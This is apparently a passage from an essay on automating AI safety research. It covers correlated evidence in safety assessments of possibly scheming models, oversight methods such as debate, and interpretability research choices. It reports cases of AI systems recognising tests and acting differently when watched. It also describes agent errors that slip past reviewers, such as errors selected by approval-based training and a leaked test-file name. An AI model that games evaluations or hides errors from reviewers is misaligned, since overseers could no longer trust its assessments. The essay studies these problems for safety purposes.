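| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance with the shared assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 32% |
| 3 | 1 in 28 | 19% |
| 10 | about 1 in 59,000 | 17% |
| 20 | about 1 in 3.5 billion | 17% |

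After the first few studies, further passes barely reduce the risk, because they can't distinguish a safe model from a scheming one if the assumption is false. A laboratory that used cheap agents to run hundreds more studies of the same kind would therefore gain almost nothing. Testing the assumption would be much more useful. If researchers could reduce the chance that it is false from 20% to 2%, ten passes would bring the risk down to about 1 in 50.

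Real evidence is more complicated because researchers may not know what assumptions their studies share. They also can't find every dependence by comparing studies in pairs. For example, if you toss two fair coins, the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two determine the third. Dependences can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

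Bowkis and colleagues mention two partial remedies. Researchers can draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of which probabilities depend on each other, but they can only include the links they know about. They could also ask an agent to pick out a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but they would have to trust the agent's choice.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

People who assess safety by hand also make mistakes about relevance and correlation, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in automated research may be harder to find.

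If developers train agents on human approval, optimisation pressure leads the agents to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Human researchers also want approval, but the pressure on them is weaker.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might save a secret test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. A reviewer who knew about this could easily fix it, but subtler clues could be harder to find, since models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from details that people overlook.

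The third reason is that copies of one agent share weights, training data and a training process, so their errors are more likely to coincide. Lorenz and Fritz's reproduction of the ransomware study provides some evidence for this. Different simulated experts running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same simulated expert running on different models differed by 4.8. After a round of feedback, the difference between experts fell to 0.5 points but the difference between models was still 4.4, so five personas on one model are a poor substitute for five experts.

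They also found that most of the simulated experts made the same mistake on one question. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the amount when a victim does pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, the product of the two numbers. The two panels ran on models from different companies, so using several developers' models wouldn't have prevented the error. Rewording the question largely fixed it.

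Agents can also produce far more research than people, which creates more opportunities for hidden connections between results and pressures reviewers to read quickly. If agents invent the metrics too, a flaw in one metric can affect every later study that uses it.

The last reason applies mainly to systems much smarter than people. The argument that such a system is safe might depend on concepts that people can't follow, so even careful readers couldn't find a mistake in it. Research agents don't yet pose this problem, because experts in the shadow evaluations could easily explain what was wrong with the agents' papers.

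### Scalable oversight and debate

One response is to help people judge better. Bowkis and colleagues suggest choosing and training reviewers carefully, making agents point out their important decisions, and using the Delphi method. In this method, experts give independent estimates, read an anonymous summary of each other's reasons, and then revise their estimates.

Whether the person or the AI writes the first analysis may also matter. Siddique argues that an engineer who starts from an AI's draft will spend most of the time checking its contents, and will find it harder to think of hazards outside the draft's categories. He cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. He proposes that people write their own analysis first, then either combine it with an independent AI analysis or ask the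 AI to look for gaps. His model of how much this helps is theoretical, but a laboratory could adopt the practice at little expense.

Bowkis and colleagues expect such measures to fall short because human judgement is limited. Researchers have therefore proposed scalable oversight, a family of methods that use AI to help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. Most of these methods break a hard question into easier ones.

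In debate, one AI defends an answer before a judge and another attacks it. Suppose the first claims that a program never sends data outside the company, because none of its 200 functions does. The second replies that function 143 does. To check this, the judge only has to read function 143. If the second AI is good at finding flaws but can't find one, the judge has some reason to believe the claim without reading all 200 functions.

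The first gap in this approach is that some of the smaller questions are still fuzzy. In the probe example, the two AIs might end up arguing about how much a result from a model organism shows about the new model. Experts can disagree about this, so the judge may have nothing like function 143 to read. Breaking the question up still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

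The other gap is in combining the answers. The claim about the program is true if all 200 smaller claims are true, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other. In the example of ten studies, every individual figure can be right while the conclusion of 1 in 59,000 is badly wrong. A good opponent might point out the shared assumption, which would be an advantage of debate. But the judge would still have to decide whether that assumption has a 20% or a 2% chance of being false, and the final risk is 1 in 6 in the first case and 1 in 50 in the second. Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods don't deal with this satisfactorily.

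Using AI as the judge brings back the problem of shared errors. *ThreatForest* (2026) presents a system that generates threat models and scores them with a panel of language models, and warns that the scorers can have the same blind spots as the generator. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested language models on reviewing assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system meets safety standards, and concluded that the models can't yet replace human reviewers.

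### The comparison with human assessments

One objection is that human safety assessments have all the same faults, since people also rely on proxies, share assumptions and approve of arguments that look convincing. Bowkis and colleagues largely agree, and give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected that mistake. A laboratory that wrongly approves a dangerous model may not get the chance to correct its mistake, whether people or agents wrote the assessment.

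The argument that AI would be worse than humans is mostly theoretical, and some evidence suggests the opposite. The automated evaluator that Bai and colleagues built for interpretability projects caught 51 failures that human experts missed. Agents could also search a large body of research for shared assumptions more thoroughly than a person. And if AI development moves too fast for human researchers, the realistic alternative to an automated assessment may be a hurried human one.

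I think the objection is right that human assessments aren't a safe standard, but it is less helpful as a defence of automation, because people still review the agents' work in these plans. The agents' errors would then add to the reviewers' own, and training the agents on reviewers' approval would select for errors that the reviewers can't see. A fair comparison would measure how many serious errors remain in human and automated assessments after review, and nobody has done this for safety assessments.

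### Testing agents on work of this kind

Bowkis and colleagues would have non-experts supervise an agent, perhaps with the help of debate, on tasks that only experts can judge. Experts would then check how often the non-experts approved a wrong answer. Researchers could also give an agent the early notes, meeting records and code from a project that people finished after the agent's training data ends, and compare how the agent continues the project with what the human team did.

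Finished projects would test judgement more directly than most benchmarks do, because the agent would have to decide what a confusing early result meant. But the human team's path isn't the only good one, and the team's conclusion may be wrong. Tasks that only experts can judge test whether a method helps non-experts catch errors that experts can see. A method that does this may still fail on errors that experts also miss.

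Another proposal is for one team to use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while a second team uses its own agents to look for them. This would show which kinds of errors get through review, though the errors an agent hides on purpose may differ from those it makes by accident.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people would have much less to review. A second agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and the score would be the accuracy of its predictions. However, if the original studies share a false assumption, the condensed ones could reproduce it and still get a perfect score.

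The most direct test of whether agents can combine evidence is to have them forecast events that depend on each other. Suppose each of five flights from an airport has a 10% chance of being late. An agent that treats the flights as independent will put the chance that all five are late at 1 in 100,000. If fog delays every flight on 5% of days, the true chance is about 1 in 20. A program can score the forecasts against the airport's records. An agent that failed this test would be a poor choice for writing safety assessments. If an agent passed, it might have learned from past flights how often fog occurs, but there are no comparable records of how often a theory about scheming models turns out to be false.

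## Deciding which problems matter

Someone has to decide which safety research to do before anyone can assess it. Interpretability researchers have had to make this decision about their own methods, and good scores did not settle it. For a time, much of the field worked on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in an early progress update that its two main goals were to scale autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In 2025, the team tested whether the features helped with a practical task, and then made autoencoder research a lower priority.

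### Testing features on a practical task

Researchers usually compared sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations and how few features they needed at once. Neither number measures whether the features match concepts the model uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of the DeepMind team therefore chose recognising harmful requests, a task that people care about for other reasons. They compared two kinds of probe on Google's Gemma 2 9B. One was a linear probe that used all the activations at one layer, and the other used only a few of the autoencoder's features. They expected the second kind to cope better with unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

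The team trained the probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, including jailbreaks the probes had not seen. Some of the harmless requests looked dangerous, such as one asking for synonyms of the words in a harmful text. The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the new requests, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A probe using a single feature could not fit its training examples. About 20 features were enough, but those probes did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

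The features did help expose a flaw in the data. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests was responding to question marks, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe too and made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

Smith and colleagues also described how the usual average of automated label scores can mislead. Suppose an autoencoder has 100,000 features, and 99,000 of them each respond to one pair of words. A language model can label these perfectly. The other 1,000 account for 95% of the activity, and nobody can tell what they mean. If a perfect label scores 1 and a useless one 0, the usual average is 0.99, but an average weighted by activity is only 0.05.

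Other groups reached similar conclusions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match several apparent advantages of autoencoders. They explain in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they repeatedly believed promising results that disappeared when they found a strong method to compare against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of these features.

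The harmful-request result did not make clear what to do next. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would still underperform. Or the autoencoders might have learned the right concepts badly, which better training could fix. Smith and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. They changed their priorities mainly because researchers had found so few compelling cases where autoencoders beat simpler methods.

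### A new way to choose projects

The team explained its new approach later in 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and thought it had made "significant tactical errors" by tracking reconstruction and sparsity. Nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be, or what researchers could do once it was.

The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety, then picks a proxy task that it can test on today's models. It aims to find out within two weeks whether a research direction shows promise, and to drop it if not. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the team, illustrated this approach with work from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested.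 When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method.

A proxy task makes progress easier to measure, but researchers still have to choose it well. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

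Some researchers think the new approach relies too much on measurement. One commenter on the post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that work continues under this approach because it beats other methods on a metric, whether or not it produces understanding.

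The DeepMind team concedes that short deadlines might cause it to miss some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. They say that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores freely, uses objective tasks mainly to validate what it finds, and has been unusually successful. This is some evidence that good researchers can choose research directions without a score to guide them.

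### A claim that neurons were readable all along

According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, Nanda had come to believe that the most ambitious vision of interpretability was "probably dead". On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata offered a much more hopeful view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 study of neuron labels. He now thinks that he and much of the field misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. He also thinks that researchers can study neurons directly.

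Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He says it detects V shapes, though researchers had long treated it as an arbitrary mixture. He argues that other neurons start responding to additional, related patterns during training. One first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself".

A neuron in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2% to 4%. Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would, because a neuron with unrelated jobs in its two directions counts as two poles with one job each.

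Cammarata calls the Qwen audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he used modern AI tools for at least part of the wider project, a re-examination of GPT-2 XL, the model in OpenAI's study. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons, but he now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, but the figure depends much more on what counts as one main meaning.

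*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a companion paper that Cammarata co-authored. The researchers used agents to write descriptions of neurons, then tested the descriptions in several ways, including by using them to predict when a neuron would fire. They conclude that neurons are sparse and predictable, and that they can be described concisely.

### How important is the result?

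Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that the day the essay came out might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose and that several of the example neurons still looked like mixtures.

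Nanda also doubts that readable neurons would give researchers a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, firing together with a neuron for socks, might form part of a plan to take over the world. Someone who labelled both neurons correctly could still miss the plan.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, considers the research important but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable because they come from different models and methods. He also quotes an observer who saw OpenAI staff outside interpretability celebrating the essay while interpretability researchers called it "fine".

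Two later studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme show why people can accept much of the claim and still disagree about how much it matters. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. This supports Cammarata, though a neuron could still mean different things at different times.

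The second study, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness similar to the one DeepMind found in sparse autoencoders. However, neurons need no extra training, steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour.

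If Cammarata is right, automated interpretability pointed researchers in the wrong direction. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI's tools could label only a small share of neurons, which strengthened the belief that single neurons often represent several unrelated ideas. But a label can also be bad because the labeller missed the pattern.

Cammarata says he reached the new interpretation of the cat and car neuron when he looked at a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and wondered what one thing they might have in common. An agent might have asked the same question, but one rewarded for improving autoencoders would have had little reason to.

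### Why choosing problems is hard to score

Finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing can take years. In the ten-failures study, an agent could train a small model and get a score in about half an hour. At that rate, it could try about 35,000 methods one after another in two years, while an agent rewarded only at the end of a two-year research programme would get one result. That result might also change later. A grader in early 2024 might have approved of moving from neurons to autoencoders, then changed the grade after DeepMind's tests and again after Cammarata's essay.

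Researchers also rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. DeepMind's team spent a year on autoencoders, for example, and nobody knows what it would have learned from a year on linear probes. Even a clear failure doesn't show that the choice was bad. A project with a one in ten chance of transforming the field might be the best one available, even though it will probably fail. An agent trained on outcomes would need many comparable projects to learn to tell a good gamble from a bad one.

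The value of success is also hard to judge because it depends on which risks people expect, so two people could agree on every experimental result and still rank the next projects differently. The DeepMind team thinks the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models, at least if they arrive soon, so it concentrates on today's most capable models. Someone who expects those systems to be very different might prefer basic science. Commenters on the team's post also disagreed about whether many modest improvements can substantially reduce the risk or whether the field needs a much deeper understanding of intelligence.

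### Measuring the choice of ideas

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents can decide what a new benchmark should measure. An agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 built ten tasks to test other research agents. Over ten rounds, it saw how well two models did on the tasks and revised the tasks in response. Muse Spark also judged whether each version was valid and useful, because an agent could otherwise make its benchmark harder by writing impossible tasks.

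In one run, the agent chose everything itself. In others, a person gave it a one-sentence aim, or a detailed plan with a list of sources. The researchers then tested the best version from each run on Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in the process. A lower score means a harder benchmark:

| Subject | Human direction | Opus 5's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 |
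| Whether a reply answers a reviewer's criticism | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Whether a reply answers a reviewer's criticism | Detailed | 65.9 |
| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | Detailed | 84.4 |

The unaided benchmark was almost useless for comparing strong models because Opus 5 scored close to the maximum. Detailed direction helped much more than a short statement of the aim, since it produced a harder benchmark. Muse Spark scored 90 on the benchmark it had chosen without direction. For the benchmark about reviewers' criticism, it scored 84.4 on the version made with one sentence of direction and 43.5 on the version made with a detailed plan.

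The comparison has several weaknesses. It included only one unaided run, each benchmark had only ten tasks, and the detailed plans supplied useful sources as well as ideas. A harder benchmark is also not necessarily more important. A further experiment controlled for the sources. After five rounds on a benchmark about hidden bugs in training code, the researchers split a run in two and gave human advice to only one branch. Both branches had the same subject and sources, but the one with advice produced a harder benchmark.

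Li and colleagues conclude that people still play a pivotal role, especially in forming ideas. They prefer that people and agents do research together, partly because they think it is safer. They expect the results to change as models improve.

Graveyard Bench, the benchmark about failed ideas, is an attempt to measure research judgement. An agent proposes an idea and loses marks if the scientific record shows that the idea leads to a dead end. The evidence includes medical practices that later trials overturned and psychology findings that other researchers could not replicate.

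A record of known dead ends gives a program something to check proposals against, but it covers only ideas that somebody has tried. An agent could avoid every dead end in it by proposing something dull, and might get no credit for noticing a promising idea that everyone else had ignored. In 2023, the record would not have helped anyone decide whether to work on sparse autoencoders, because the relevant failures had not happened yet.

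Experts' ratings of untested ideas are not a reliable substitute for results. For three of the failures in Anthropic's ten-failures study, no idea from experienced researchers worked. In the shadow evaluations, the agents began with sensible hypotheses but wrote papers that the experts rejected.

### When human direction didn't help

In the ten-failures study, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own, which seems to contradict *Aligning Autoresearch*.

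In that study, however, people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks, so the human ideas were only about how to raise an existing score. In the study by Li and colleagues, the agents had to decide what to measure, and human direction helped with that decision. The two results are compatible if agents are better at searching for solutions than at defining problems.

Suppose a laboratory asks agents to make a model more honest. If people supply five good honesty benchmarks, the agents may not need advice about training methods. If the agents choose the benchmarks themselves, they may leave out the case where a model misleads people without stating anything false. Advice about training methods would not fix that omission, and the agents' scores would not reveal it. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in describing its automated research intern, for which people still set the research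 priorities.

### Could agents learn this judgement?

The contrary view is that choosing good problems is a skill like any other, which models can learn from enough examples. The idea appears as a heading in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi: "There is accounting for taste, given enough data."

Automated research could supply a lot of that data. People often leave failed projects unpublished, but agents can record every idea they try. Agents would also let a laboratory pursue several directions at once, including some it would otherwise have ignored, and see how they turn out. A model trained on thousands of these records might learn to predict which ideas will work. Expert judgements could help as well. A few hundred rated objections were enough to make a fairly small model much better at judging arguments.

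This approach should work best for short projects, where results arrive quickly. For long ones, a laboratory would have to train the model on early signs of a project's promise, which have misled interpretability researchers before. Autoencoders looked promising until researchers compared them with strong alternatives. Single neurons looked hopeless in 2023 but may turn out to be mostly readable. A model trained on those early results might have made the same choices as the field.

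A model that chose problems only as well as people do would still be useful if it chose faster or noticed mistakes sooner. People are not a high standard here, since Cammarata took years to question an interpretation he had helped popularise. A laboratory could test a model's judgement on past research by asking one trained only on older data to rank several research directions, then comparing its ranking with what researchers later learned.

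More data would help less with deciding which successes matter. Research records can show that a probe detected harmful requests or that a neuron's description predicted its activity, but not yet which line of research will prevent a serious failure in a system that nobody has built. A model trained on researchers' opinions about which research will do so would learn their view of the risks, including any mistakes they share.
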